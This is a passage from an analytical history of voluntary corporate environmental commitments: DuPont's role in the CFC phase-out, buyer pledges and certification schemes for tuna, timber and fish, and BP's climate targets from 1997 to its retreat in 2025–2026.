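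The London meeting also had to bring in poorer countries, which were using more CFCs every year and could have undone the treaty by staying out. Rich countries set up a fund to pay for these countries' conversion but refused to make companies license their technology, which protected DuPont's investment in substitutes. By 2013 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty, and the world had phased out 98% of the chemicals the treaty controls. According to the 2013 review, emissions could have destroyed up to two thirds of the ozone layer by 2065 without such controls.

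If DuPont had not announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, another producer might well have done so. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, who pressed for the announcement, warned colleagues that competitors would withdraw publicly if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. ICI, the British producer, played down the news, saying it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually go. A second United Nations review in 1991 predicted that world consumption would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, six years ahead of the original schedule, and that virtually all of it could end between 1995 and 1997. Given these projections, governments would very likely have agreed to a full phase-out in Copenhagen in November 1992 even if they had not done so earlier. At that meeting, they brought the deadline for most CFCs forward to January 1996. Without DuPont's announcement,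 the 1990 London meeting might have produced a deep cut instead of a complete ban, which might have come two years later.

DuPont's change of position in September 1986 probably had more influence. Until then the producers had jointly opposed international limits, and some, such as France's Atochem, opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. If DuPont had stayed with them, Congress might have passed an American law, and European governments would have had less reason to do the same than in 1978, when most declined to follow the United States. But the change was not self-restraint, because in 1986 DuPont kept selling as many CFCs as before while it asked governments to set a limit for everyone.

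## Buyers' pledges on tuna, timber and fish since 1990

DuPont could decide only what its own factories made, but a large buyer can change what its suppliers do, because those that refuse its terms lose its orders. In April 1990 StarKist, the world's largest tuna canner, promised to stop buying tuna from boats that set their nets around dolphins, and its two main American rivals made the same promise within hours. Over the next sixteen years the retailers B&Q, Home Depot and Walmart and the consumer-goods company Unilever made similar pledges about wood and fish. Their demand helped build two large private certification standards, which are rules run by a non-governmental body, with independent audits and usually a label. The pledges spread quickly, but it is much harder to show how far they improved forests and fish stocks.

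### What a buyer's pledge can force

A buyer can keep its pledge without any supplier changing how it works if enough acceptable goods already exist.

Suppose 40% of the tuna on a market already comes from boats that leave dolphins alone. Canners with 35% of all purchases can promise to buy only that kind and get it from those boats. If canners with 75% make the promise, there is not enough to go round. With total sales unchanged, the smallest share of supply that has to change is

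*b* − *g* = 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35,

where *b* is the pledging buyers' share of purchases and *g* is the share of supply that already qualifies. If *g* is larger than *b*, nothing has to change.

StarKist had 35% of the American tuna market, according to the Deseret News' *Tuna canners net praise with dolphin policy*, and the three biggest canners together had about 75%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tuna Canners Pledge Policy to Protect Dolphin* (1990). StarKist's pledge might have changed little at sea if its rivals had not followed.

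A buyer can also influence producers whom its own government cannot easily regulate. The Los Angeles Times' *Please Pass the ‘Dolphin Safe’ Tuna* reported that American boats killed fewer than 20,000 dolphins a year, while foreign boats, mostly Latin American, killed about 80,000 and sold most of their catch in the United States. Restraint by every American boat owner would have prevented at most a fifth of the deaths, but the canners' terms applied to the foreign boats too.

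### Tuna

In the eastern tropical Pacific, dolphins swim above schools of yellowfin tuna. Fishermen look for the dolphins and surround both with a purse seine, a net that closes at the bottom. They then haul in the tuna, and dolphins that cannot get out of the net drown.

Campaigners had boycotted canned tuna since the early 1970s without success. In 1988 Samuel LaBudde, a biologist backed by the environmental group Earth Island Institute, returned with secretly filmed video of dolphins dying in tuna nets. StarKist began to consider a change later that year as complaints grew, but it worried about finding other sources of fish, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Film Turns Tide for Dolphins at StarKist Tuna* (1990). In December 1989 Jerry Moss, a record-company chairman, had lunch with Anthony O'Reilly, the head of StarKist's parent company, Heinz, and told him that Heinz was big enough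 to solve the problem in one move.

StarKist's sacrifice was modest. The canners expected to raise the price of a can by no more than a few cents, and StarKist's market research suggested that shoppers would pay it. A few tiny brands already sold "dolphin safe" tuna, and StarKist's large rivals were at least partly prepared to switch. Bumble Bee announced that it would "now implement its plan" to stop buying tuna that was not dolphin safe, and members of Congress had already introduced bills to require labels. Without StarKist, the big canners would probably have changed within a year or two.

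The pledge was harder on the boat owners. August Felando, the president of their trade association, pointed out that his members had killed 12,643 dolphins the previous year, well under the government's limit of 20,500. He predicted that foreign boats would keep netting dolphins and sell their tuna to Europe, and that American boats would turn to schools of younger tuna, which do not swim with dolphins. The second worry was reasonable, because nets set around floating objects, a common alternative, catch far more young tuna and other animals than nets set around dolphins. Fishermen who caught albacore tuna on lines welcomed the pledge, which cost them nothing and burdened their competitors.

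Some other buyers did step in. By December 1990 Earth Island Institute was saying that Italian canneries were buying up the cheap yellowfin (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The institute was also attacking Bumble Bee in newspaper advertisements over whether its tuna was dolphin-safe. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Dolphin-Safe’ Claims Remain Cause for Debate* reported that the coalition behind the campaign had not yet endorsed any canner's claim.

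Congress had just passed the Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act of 28 November 1990. The Act made it unlawful to call tuna "dolphin safe" if the boats had caught it in ways the Act defined as harmful, according to the passage quoted in Dolphin Project's *Did Dolphins Die for Your Tuna Sandwich?*. Congress codified the meaning of the canners' promise but did not require anyone to sell dolphin-safe tuna.

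A separate American law barred imports from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins. In 1991 Mexico challenged both the ban and the labelling rules under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). The panel objected to the import ban but accepted the label, which left shoppers free to choose. Mexico tried again at the WTO in 2008 and won in 2012, because the American rules were stricter in Mexico's fishing grounds than elsewhere. The United States responded by tightening the rules for everyone else. Hall (2016), in *Dolphin-Safe Tuna Rules Just Got Tougher*, attributes the stricter 2016 rules to the dispute with Mexico rather than to public pressure. The WTO accepted the American rules in 2018.

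Dolphin deaths fell steeply, to below 4,000 by 1993. Garcia's *Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act Signed* credits the 1990 Act. But in 1992 the fishing nations, including Mexico, also agreed to put observers on boats and limit the number of dolphins each boat could kill. Many crews kept encircling dolphins but got better at releasing them alive. The canners' pledge gave the foreign fleets a reason to negotiate, and the observers and limits probably caused much of the remaining decline. The canners' own standard spread further, to over 90% of the world's tuna industry according to Earth Island Institute's *25th anniversary of dolphin safe tuna*, though the Institute is a campaigner estimating its own success. In *How ‘dolphin safe’ is canned tuna, really?*, Ebersole (2021) reported claims that all three American brands were misleading shoppers.

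### Timber

A newspaper asked B&Q, a British chain of do-it-yourself stores, how much tropical timber it stocked. Its marketing director realised that he did not know, according to The Independent's *B&Q goes to root of its problems*. A year later the company hired an environmental consultant, Alan Knight, with an annual budget of £500,000. B&Q aimed to trace all its wood by 1993, buy only wood it knew to be sustainable by the end of 1995, and have it all independently certified by 1999.

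Campaigners were also pressing B&Q. *B&Quit!* (1991), in the radical environmental network Earth First!'s *Action Update*, describes pickets at local stores. It also complains that B&Q had taken its 1995 deadline from the conservation organisation WWF, which had apparently set it by simply halving the time that the tropical timber trade wanted.

In 1991 B&Q joined a group of companies that WWF had organised to change how they bought wood. Tracing the wood revealed that many suppliers' claims of sustainability were unfounded or impossible to prove, Knight told the trade magazine TTJ. B&Q could not inspect forests all over the world, so Knight and WWF decided to build on certification schemes that had already started in the United States. In 1993 WWF, B&Q and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Knight told TTJ that having one label on every product was best for business.

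B&Q met the first target and says it met the second, but it missed the third. In the early 2000s about 70% of the relevant stock had FSC certification and another 20% had a certificate from a Finnish national scheme. B&Q took about twenty years to reach 100% proven responsible sources, and Insight DIY's *B&Q becomes first retailer to source 100% responsibly sourced wood* reports that no other major British retailer had yet done so. WWF's *Timber Scorecard 2019* covers 122 companies important to the British market, and more than a third of them reported that at least 85% of their material was legal and sustainable. WWF still judged sector-wide change to be slow. Other British firms followed B&Q, but most had not caught up nearly thirty years after its first target.

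### From the forest to the label

Certification lets a shopper rely on something that happened thousands of miles away. It has four steps, much the same for wood and fish:

1. The scheme writes principles. In the FSC, business, social and environmental members have equal voting power, so timber companies cannot write the rules alone.
2. An independent auditor, whom the scheme has accredited, checks the forest or fishery against the principles. It returns every year and reassesses the site fully every five years.
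3. Every company that owns the goods on their way to the shop, such as a sawmill, an importer or a furniture maker, gets its own certificate. To earn it, the company must keep certified material separate or account for the quantities it mixes. This is the chain of custody.
4. If the chain is unbroken, the seller may use the label.

At the end of 2025 there were 1,678 FSC forest certificates and 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates, according to FSC (2026). The forest owner pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Accreditation and the right of outsiders to object limit this problem but do not remove it.

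Wood also easily loses its certification along the supply chain. The Home Depot's *Sustainable Forestry Report* (2024) draws on a survey of the American retailer's suppliers for the 2022 financial year. About 12.3% of its wood came from FSC-certified forests, but only 4.2% of the total reached its stores as FSC-certified. Most of the difference probably passed through at least one company that had no certificate, perhaps because it saw no reason to pay for one.

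### Home Depot and the rival schemes

The Christian Science Monitor's *'Good wood' labeling* reports that activists picketed 150 Home Depot stores in 1998 and 1999, sometimes climbing down from the roofs or chaining themselves to piles of old-growth wood. Investors also filed a shareholder resolution. On 26 August 1999 the chief executive, Arthur Blank, promised that by the end of 2002 the company would sell no wood from endangered areas and would give preference to certified wood. BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999) reported that the company sold close to 10% of the world's lumber and called the promise "somewhat vague".

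Home Depot's main rival, Lowe's, followed within a year and went further. Lowe's (2000) immediately banned wood from the Great Bear Rainforest in British Columbia and named the FSC as its preferred scheme. The same campaign groups had pressured both companies, so Lowe's was not responding only to Home Depot. Even so, its policy shows that the largest buyer's pledge can become a minimum for the next buyer.

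The timber companies responded by offering retailers other certificates. American producers had already set up the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994 through their trade association. European forest owners founded another body in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which approves national schemes instead of certifying forests to a single world standard. It later endorsed the SFI. Producers had much more influence over these schemes than over the FSC. Paper and timber companies such as Weyerhaeuser, Stora Enso and UPM are still among the PEFC's international members, according to PEFC (2025).

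This was self-regulation meant to pre-empt a private rule. A retailer that asked for "certified" wood could now get it from producers who had never faced the FSC's demands. The rivalry did improve the weaker schemes. The SFI, for example, began with companies reporting on themselves and later brought in outside auditors.

Retailers struggled to turn down the extra supply. TTJ's *DIY sustainable sourcing* reports that B&Q accepted PEFC certificates for non-tropical wood but required FSC certification for tropical wood, because it found the other schemes' social rules too weak there. Home Depot counts wood certified under any of the schemes. By its figures, about 61.6% of its wood is certified, and nearly half of all its wood is certified only by the FSC's rivals.

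Home Depot requires FSC certification for wood from a few regions, including the Amazon and Congo basins. Those two regions supplied less than 1% of its wood products when it announced the rule, according to Albany CEO's *The Home Depot Strengthens Forestry Protection and Improves Chemical Standards* (2017). In 2022 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, complained in *Home Depot* that the company had never defined the "endangered" forests in its 1999 promise and had fallen behind Lowe's. The company's later report adds more regions, with a 2026 deadline for them, but the company accepts plantation wood or any third-party certificate there.

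The rival schemes now cover more forest than the FSC:

| Scheme | Certified forest, end of 2025 | Share of the world's forest |
|---|---|---|
| FSC | 171.4 million hectares | 4.2% |
| PEFC, all national schemes | 296.0 million hectares | 7.3% |
| SFI alone (part of the PEFC total) | 144.9 million hectares | 3.6% |

The shares are calculated from the world forest area of 4.06 billion hectares given in Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified*. Many forests have both FSC and PEFC certificates, so adding the two figures would count those forests twice. Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024* puts the combined share at about 9.7% after removing the overlap.

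Certification has also grown mostly where it was easiest to get. B&Q's critics were worried about tropical hardwood, but only about 8% of FSC-certified forest is tropical, and 82% of PEFC-certified forest is in North America and Europe. Owners of well-regulated northern forests could get a certificate with few changes, while loggers who cleared tropical forest often sold to buyers who did not ask for one.

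### Fish

Unilever, then one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish, needed white fish for its Birds Eye and Iglo brands, so it had a direct interest in stopping overfishing. The cod fishery off Newfoundland had collapsed in 1992. Unilever began talking to WWF in 1995, and in 1996 the two announced that they would set up the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), modelled on forest certification. In a statement that year, reproduced in ICSF's *Marine Stewardship Council*, WWF predicted that "where industry and the market lead, governments will likely follow".

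Unilever also promised to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by the end of 2005. It wrote to every supplier asking them to confirm that their fish was legally caught and not from species threatened with extinction, and dropped those who could not, according to its *Fishing for the future II* (2003). It then graded fisheries red, yellow or green on their research, quotas, other rules, enforcement and long-term plans.

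At the end of 2002, more than a third of Unilever's fish came from sources it considered sustainable, but only 5% had an MSC certificate. The company warned in early 2003 that it would miss its target, and later that year forecast that it would reach three quarters. It reached 56% for fish used in Europe, according to its *Environmental and Social Report 2005*.

The share of Unilever's European fish products made from MSC-certified fish rose from 4% in 2004 to 46% in 2005, mainly because the huge Alaskan pollock fishery won certification that year. Unilever blamed slow progress in the fisheries for missing its target. A canner can refuse fish caught with a particular kind of net, but only governments can set the quota for a whole sea, and several were slow to do so.

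In February 2006 Unilever announced that it would sell most of its European frozen-food business. The MSC survived the loss of its founding customer because it had been independent since 1999. Findus, which owns some of the same brands, reports in *Wild Caught Fish & Seafood* that over 90% of its wild fish is now MSC-certified. Unilever's pledge would probably not have outlasted its fish business if it had remained an internal purchasing rule.

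The same month, Walmart announced that within three to five years all its wild-caught fish for North America would come from MSC-certified fisheries, according to Gallagher (2006), in *Wal-Mart Sets 100% Sustainable Fish Goal*. The pledge did not cover farmed fish, breaded fish or other processed products, according to *Wal-Mart to source fish sustainably*. In 2011 the company changed its policy to also accept equivalent certificates, fisheries still under assessment and "credible" improvement projects, as Rice (2013) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Jeffrey Rice*.

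Alaska's salmon producers tested the wider policy when most of them left the MSC in 2012, partly over its rising costs, and used a certificate developed for the state's seafood marketing body. Walmart was still refusing that certificate in July 2013, and the Environmental Law Institute agreed in *Major Retailer Lauded for Demanding Credible Fishery Certification* (2013) that it did not match the MSC's. Fishermen and an Alaskan senator objected to the refusal. Walmart accepted the certificate in January 2014 (Sackton 2014).

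Despite its size, Walmart had less power over Alaskan salmon producers than its pledge suggested. It could have stopped buying from any one fishing company, but the producers acted together, and Walmart did not want to stop selling Alaskan salmon. A buyer's terms are hard to enforce when suppliers control a product its customers want and can offer a different label. Walmart did extend its policy to its own-brand canned tuna in 2020, again accepting either an MSC certificate or an improvement project, and it relied on suppliers' reports about the improvement projects (Walmart (2020)).

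### What the law copied

No large market has made FSC or MSC certification compulsory. In timber, legislators wrote a narrower rule against illegal wood. In 2008 Congress amended the Lacey Act, an old wildlife law, to ban trade in wood logged illegally in its country of origin. Importers also had to declare the species and the country of harvest. Environmental groups supported the change, and so did American timber producers, because cheap illegal wood was undercutting their prices. This Bootleggers and Baptists coalition owed more to the producers' complaints about imports than to any retailer's pledge.

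The European Union adopted a similar ban in 2010, which applied from 2013 and required importers to assess the risk that their wood was illegal. It left out some products, such as printed books and chairs. In its *Timber scorecard 2017* (2017), WWF asked British companies to join its call to close such loopholes. Like other first movers, retailers that had already traced their wood had an interest in seeing their competitors held to the same rules.

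The European Union's 2023 deforestation regulation bars the sale of wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya from land deforested after 2020, even if the clearing was legal. Sellers must give the location of the land. They may use a certificate as evidence when they assess risk, but they must still do the assessment. Governments have postponed the regulation twice, most recently in December 2025, when they moved the start date for large companies to the end of 2026.

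Governments copied the certification schemes more directly when deciding what to buy and how to manage their own land. Since 2009 the British government has required its departments to buy legal and sustainable timber, and it accepts FSC and PEFC certificates as evidence. Germany's governing parties agreed to manage federal forests at least to the standards of the FSC or Naturland, a German scheme, according to *Sustainable forestry* by the country's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. Such commitments can lapse, as when the state of Hesse took more than 340,000 hectares of its own forest out of the FSC in 2024. Certified forest area is also one of the official indicators for the United Nations' development goals, according to Our World in Data's *Forest certified for sustainable use*.

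### Whether certified forests and fisheries do better

Certification costs least for owners whose forests already nearly meet the standard, so simply comparing certified and uncertified forests overstates its effect. To address this, researchers compare certified forests with uncertified ones that were similar before certification, or follow the same forests over time. Studies of industry codes in other sectors have the same problem.

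The results for deforestation are mixed. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, followed forests in Mexico and found no detectable effect of FSC certification. Owners who seek certification usually plan to keep harvesting their forests rather than clear them, so this finding is weaker evidence against certification than it seems. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared similar villages and found that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 but left more small gaps in the forest. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025), in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, described the earlier evidence as inconclusive and compared whole countries, a less precise method because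 many other factors affect a country's forests.

Certification may affect a forest's wildlife more than it affects deforestation. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts et al., 2024) is a camera-trap study of fourteen logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified. The cameras recorded more mammals in the certified areas, especially large ones such as elephants and gorillas, probably because certified companies close old logging roads and control hunting. The study did not measure the animals before certification, so some of the difference may predate it.

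FoodBev reported in about 2017 that MSC-certified fisheries landed 12% of the world's marine catch, against a target of 20% by 2020. The MSC has since reported roughly 15%. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez et al., 2012) compared 45 certified stocks with 179 others and found that 74% of the certified stocks, but only 44% of the others, were large enough to support the highest sustainable catch. *Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* (Froese and Proelss, 2012) calculated that 31% of the MSC stocks with adequate data were overfished and still subject to overfishing. The dispute was largely about how to define an overfished stock.

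Even the favourable result mainly shows that the label identifies fish from healthier stocks. That is useful to shoppers, but it does not show that certification made the stocks healthier. The Alaskan pollock that transformed Unilever's figures in 2005 came from American waters where the government already put observers on boats and set catch limits, so certification probably had more effect on the packaging of European fish fingers than on the fishery.

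## BP's break with the oil industry on climate change, 1997–2026

In May 1997 British Petroleum (BP) broke with the rest of the oil industry by accepting that the risk of climate change called for action. It then quickly cut the emissions from its own oil fields and refineries at no net cost, and several other companies set similar targets. In 2020 it promised to produce less oil and gas, which was much harder. Most of the harm an oil company does to the climate comes when customers burn what it sells, so it can't easily switch products the way a shop can replace uncertified wood or a canner can buy tuna from other boats. BP weakened the promise within three years and dropped it within five.

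### What Browne said at Stanford

John Browne, BP's chief executive, spoke about climate change at Stanford University on 19 May 1997, seven months before governments met in Kyoto to agree limits on greenhouse gases. Most oil companies were then questioning the science and lobbying against regulation (Murray, 2022, *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action*). Browne accepted that scientists had reached "an effective consensus" that people were influencing the climate. He argued that companies should consider policy once they could no longer discount that possibility, rather than wait for conclusive proof.

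*Climate Change Speech* (Browne, 1997) contains five commitments. BP would control its own carbon dioxide emissions, fund more research, try joint projects with other organisations, such as protecting forests in Bolivia, develop alternative energy, chiefly solar power, and take part in the policy debate. The only numerical goal was $1 billion in solar sales within a decade, and Browne set no target for emissions.

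The largest omission from BP's five commitments was any limit on emissions from the products it sold. Browne told the audience that BP's operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and that the total was about 95 million including customers' use of BP's products. The products therefore accounted for more than 90% of the emissions. He said alternative energy was "not instead of oil and gas. It is additional." He expected world oil demand to grow from 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million in ten years, which would be "very profitable" for efficient companies.

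Browne came closest to a promise about BP's products when he expressed the hope that the company could move "over time" towards substantially reducing the emissions from their use. An edited version in a trade journal, *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says* (Browne, 1997), goes further and also refers to moving toward eliminating those emissions. Neither version gives a date.

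An unnamed industry figure told reporters of Browne, "He's out of the church," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, offered "one cheer for BP". Browne recalled in *A fractured future* (2013) that other chief executives asked whether he had lost the plot, while some campaigners accused him of "greenwash", meaning environmental talk that hides business as usual.

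### A market inside the company

In September 1998 BP promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a New York environmental group that favours market methods, noted in *EDF Praises BP'S Commitment To Cutting Greenhouse Pollutants* that this was double the overall cut industrialised countries had accepted at Kyoto. EDF was helping BP design an internal emissions market.

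BP tested the market from 14 September 1998 in 12 volunteer business units, drawn from exploration, refining and chemicals, according to edie's *Into the melting pot*. In January 2000 it extended the system to the whole company, by then called BP Amoco after a merger. The scheme worked like this:

1. BP set a cap on its total emissions, in line with the 10% target.
2. It divided the cap among its business units as permits to emit a given number of tonnes.
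3. A unit that could cut cheaply went below its cap and sold the permits it no longer needed. A unit that found cutting expensive bought them.
4. Each unit had to hold enough permits to cover what it had emitted.

In the first trade, the Foinaven oil field in the North Sea bought permits for 10,000 tons at $17 each, according to CFO, a finance magazine. Suppose Foinaven would have had to spend $40 a ton to cut those emissions itself, while the seller could cut the same amount for $5 a ton. Foinaven pays $170,000 instead of $400,000, and the seller makes $120,000 after its costs. BP as a whole spends $50,000 instead of $400,000 for the same reduction.

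No cash changed hands in BP's permit trading, according to the London Review of Books' *The political economy of carbon trading*. But edie's *BP Amoco's climate change website makes pro-Kyoto stance clear* reports that meeting the emission targets was part of the performance requirements, so managers had a reason to care. BP commissioned an independent team, including the accountants KPMG, to verify its emissions. Permit prices averaged $7.60 a tonne in 2000 and $36 in 2001, according to the trade magazine Environmental Finance.

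It is unclear whether the trading itself did much to cut emissions. BP's units traded just over 1.5 million tons in the first full year, according to Morgheim, or about 2% of the company's emissions, so most units must have met most of their caps themselves. A Stanford research page, *BP's emissions trading system*, points out that observers credited the market with BP's success before anyone had studied what made managers cut emissions. Measuring emissions for the first time and judging managers on the result may have mattered more than the price.

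### Why the target was cheap to meet

In March 2002 Browne announced that BP had already met its 2010 target, cutting emissions by more than nine million tonnes, to about 80 million, at no net cost (BP's *Speech by Chief Executive* (2002)). He did not say how much each measure contributed. Convenience Store News' *Environmentally Responsible* lists fewer leaks and less flaring, which saved money, along with better efficiency and cleaner fuels. If the net cost was zero, the savings from some measures must have covered the cost of the others.

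Oil often comes out of the ground with natural gas, and companies that can't easily sell the gas burn it (flaring) or release it (venting). Burning a little over a third of a tonne of methane produces a tonne of carbon dioxide. At $2 per million British thermal units, roughly the American price in 1998, that much methane would have sold for about $38, more than twice the price of Foinaven's permits.

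Fixing leaks was an even easier way to meet the target. A tonne of unburned methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the time, so a manager who plugged a one-tonne leak saved about $100 worth of gas and freed permits worth $357 at the Foinaven price. Repairs and pipelines cost money, which is why the gas had been escaping, but many evidently paid for themselves once someone looked into them.

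The 1990 baseline also helped, because reductions BP had made before it set the target counted towards the target. Browne said in his 1997 speech that BP had already cut flaring in Norway to less than a fifth of its 1991 level, mainly through "very simple, low cost measures". Most of the first 10% probably came from routine improvements that BP had neglected, though the target got them done sooner.

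The reduction was also small compared with the emissions from the products BP sold. A 10% cut in emissions from operations equalled about 1% of the 95 million tonnes of carbon that Browne had attributed to BP's operations and products together. In 2002 BP planned to increase its oil and gas output by 5.5% a year. If emissions from its products grew at the same rate, the growth would cancel the whole reduction in about ten weeks, or somewhat longer if most of it came from gas, which releases less carbon than oil.

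BP's next target was to hold its net emissions steady for a decade. Without further action, Browne said, operational emissions would rise from 80 million to 130 million tonnes by 2012. He expected greater efficiency to deliver about half of the necessary reduction, with the rest coming largely from credits for selling natural gas and cleaner fuels. BP would take credit when a customer switched from coal to its gas, although its target excluded the emissions from burning that gas.

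### Which companies followed

Soon after the speech, BP left the Global Climate Coalition, a corporate lobby that opposed early action to cut greenhouse gases. Shell left shortly afterwards, and the campaigning website DeSmog, in *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for*, credits Browne with the coalition's eventual collapse. He made it harder for the coalition to speak for the whole industry. But it lasted until 2002, and by then it had also won much of what it wanted, because President George W. Bush had withdrawn the United States from the Kyoto agreement in 2001.

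Shell copied BP's approach closely. It promised to cut its emissions to 10% below 1990 levels by 2002 (Margolick and Russell, *Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reduction Targets*) and opened its own internal emissions market. That market was weaker than BP's, covering 30% of Shell's emissions and requiring a cut of only 2% over three years (edie, *Shell launches its own emissions trading scheme*). Because it was voluntary, it attracted units that already had cheap cuts to make, and permits traded at $2 to $4. Hone, a Shell official, compared it to playing with "Monopoly money", according to Environmental Finance.

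The Partnership for Climate Action, which EDF ran with BP, Shell, DuPont, the Canadian oil company Suncor and several aluminium and electricity producers, required each corporate member to adopt a firm target for its own emissions. An oil company could therefore meet its target while selling more oil.

Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999, refused to follow BP. According to DeSmog, it chose to continue the lobbying and public-relations fight with new allies in place of the coalition. Fear of investors does not explain the refusal well, because BP's share price rose from 359.5p to 655.4p in the three years after the speech, about twice as fast as Exxon's. Mergers and cost savings probably account for much of that rise, but investors did not punish Browne for talking about climate change. Browne told Murray that most of his peers thought his position "eminently ignorable".

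### How far BP shaped British and European law

Britain began a voluntary emissions market in 2002, and the European Union began a compulsory one in January 2005. Both used caps and tradeable permits, as BP had. The Stanford page reports that countries and firms considering such systems often cited BP as a "guiding star".

BP had more direct influence in Britain. In Process Engineering's *BP Amoco leans towards tradeable emission permits*, a BP representative named Chase argues for permits in place of a planned energy tax. Permits can cost a company much less than a tax if the government gives most of them out for free. A refinery that emits a million tonnes would pay £10 million under a tax of £10 a tonne. With free permits for 950,000 tonnes, it would pay only £500,000 for the other 50,000 at the same price. In both cases, it would save £10 by cutting one more tonne.

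A joint government-industry working group designed the British scheme, according to the Government of Canada (2002), and BP was among the first sellers when trading began. The National Audit Office's *The UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (2004) estimated that the scheme would save 3.96 million tonnes in 2006, only about 6% of what the government hoped to achieve through its climate policies.

The European carbon market had origins other than BP's pilot. According to the London Review of Books article, a carbon tax had failed in the early 1990s because any member state could veto a tax, whereas emissions trading counted as an environmental measure, which a qualified majority could pass. The United States had been trading permits for sulphur dioxide since 1995. In December 1997, nine months before BP's pilot began, the Kyoto agreement allowed countries to trade emission cuts, a provision the United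 States had insisted on.

BP and the governments also learned from the same people. Joseph Goffman, an Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) lawyer who had largely drafted the American sulphur-trading law, joined the group that worked with BP on its internal market, according to EDF's *British Petroleum Announces Plan to Measure And Report Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. The European Union would very likely have chosen emissions trading even without BP, because its voting rules and the American precedent would have been the same.

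BP's success was also a poor guide to setting caps, the hardest part of a public scheme. A single management had set all of BP's caps, whereas in Europe each government proposed allowances for its own industries, and most were generous. The European law copied a method that BP had tried, but applied it less strictly. When traders learned in 2006 that companies had more allowances than they needed, their price fell from a peak of €31 a tonne to almost nothing.

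BP also did not press very hard for the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that would have bound its rivals. A spokesperson told edie that everything BP did "reflects Kyoto", but that the timing of ratification was "a political decision" and the company stepped back from it. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted early ratification. Browne told Murray in 2022 that he would "probably" have welcomed more regulation, since a company can achieve only so much alone.

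### From "Beyond Petroleum" to the retreat of 2025

In 2000 BP adopted a green and yellow sunburst logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum". It was expanding in solar power, where it claimed 17% of the world market in 2002, but it remained overwhelmingly an oil and gas company. In 2010 an explosion on a rig drilling BP's Macondo well killed 11 people and caused one of the worst oil spills in history. BP set aside $69 billion to cover the resulting costs.

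In 2018, more than twenty years after Browne's speech, BP's targets still covered only its operations. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, BP promised no net growth in operational emissions until 2025 and linked the pay of about 36,000 employees to part of the plan. BP also set a limit on the share of its gas that leaked, and later reported meeting it. But a specialist at EDF told reporters that companies usually calculated such leaks at a desk, using old assumptions that often understated them (E&E News' *BP already hit its methane targets. Or did it?*).

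BP extended its restraint to oil and gas production in 2020, under a new chief executive, Bernard Looney. He announced an aim of net zero emissions by 2050, and in BP (2020) he called the change "a tremendous business opportunity". In August BP said it would produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. It also planned to increase its low-carbon investment tenfold, from about $0.5 billion to around $5 billion a year.

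This promise was far more costly than the one in 1998, but it still had gaps. BP's aim for its products covered emissions from the oil and gas it produced, about 361 million tonnes in 2019. It excluded fuel that BP bought from others and resold, as well as BP's stake in the Russian producer Rosneft. *Part 1 BP GHG emissions* (2022), by the Australian shareholder group ACCR, estimates that everything BP sold in 2020 caused 2,329 million tonnes of emissions when Rosneft is included. BP also expected to shrink partly by selling oil fields, which could keep producing under new owners.

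Oil and gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 BP reduced its planned production cut from 40% to about 25%. Its matching aim, to cut emissions from production by 35–40% by 2030, fell to 20–30%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the weaker aim allowed about 45 million more tonnes of emissions a year, five times what BP had saved in its operations by 2001. Shell also abandoned a 2035 emissions target and weakened a 2030 one (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*).

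In February 2025, soon after the activist hedge fund Elliott took a stake of about 5%, BP gave up the production cut altogether and decided to raise output by 2030. It also decided to spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas and to cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year. It kept some weaker aims, including an 8–10% reduction in the average carbon intensity of the energy it sells, according to BP's *Getting to net zero*. Carbon intensity means emissions per unit of energy, so a company can lower it by selling more electricity without selling less oil.

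Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026, has continued on this course and put BP's American biogas business up for sale. In October BP reported an underlying quarterly profit of $8.46 billion, its highest in 18 years, because war in Iran had raised prices and refining margins. It also wrote down about $4 billion, mostly on low-carbon businesses, after write-downs of more than $5 billion in the preceding months (The National's *BP posts highest quarterly profit in 18 years* (2026)). O'Neill is due to present her strategy on 15 December.

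Some shareholders have resisted BP's change of climate strategy. At the April 2026 annual meeting, the board asked to cancel two earlier resolutions that require BP to publish climate information. It needed 75% of the votes and got about 47%, according to Boursorama's *Les actionnaires de BP infligent un revers cinglant à la nouvelle direction*. Legal & General, BP's eighth-largest shareholder, said it was "deeply concerned" about the change (City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM*). Investors kept the reporting requirements in place but did not stop BP from pumping more oil.

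### Why output did not follow the talk

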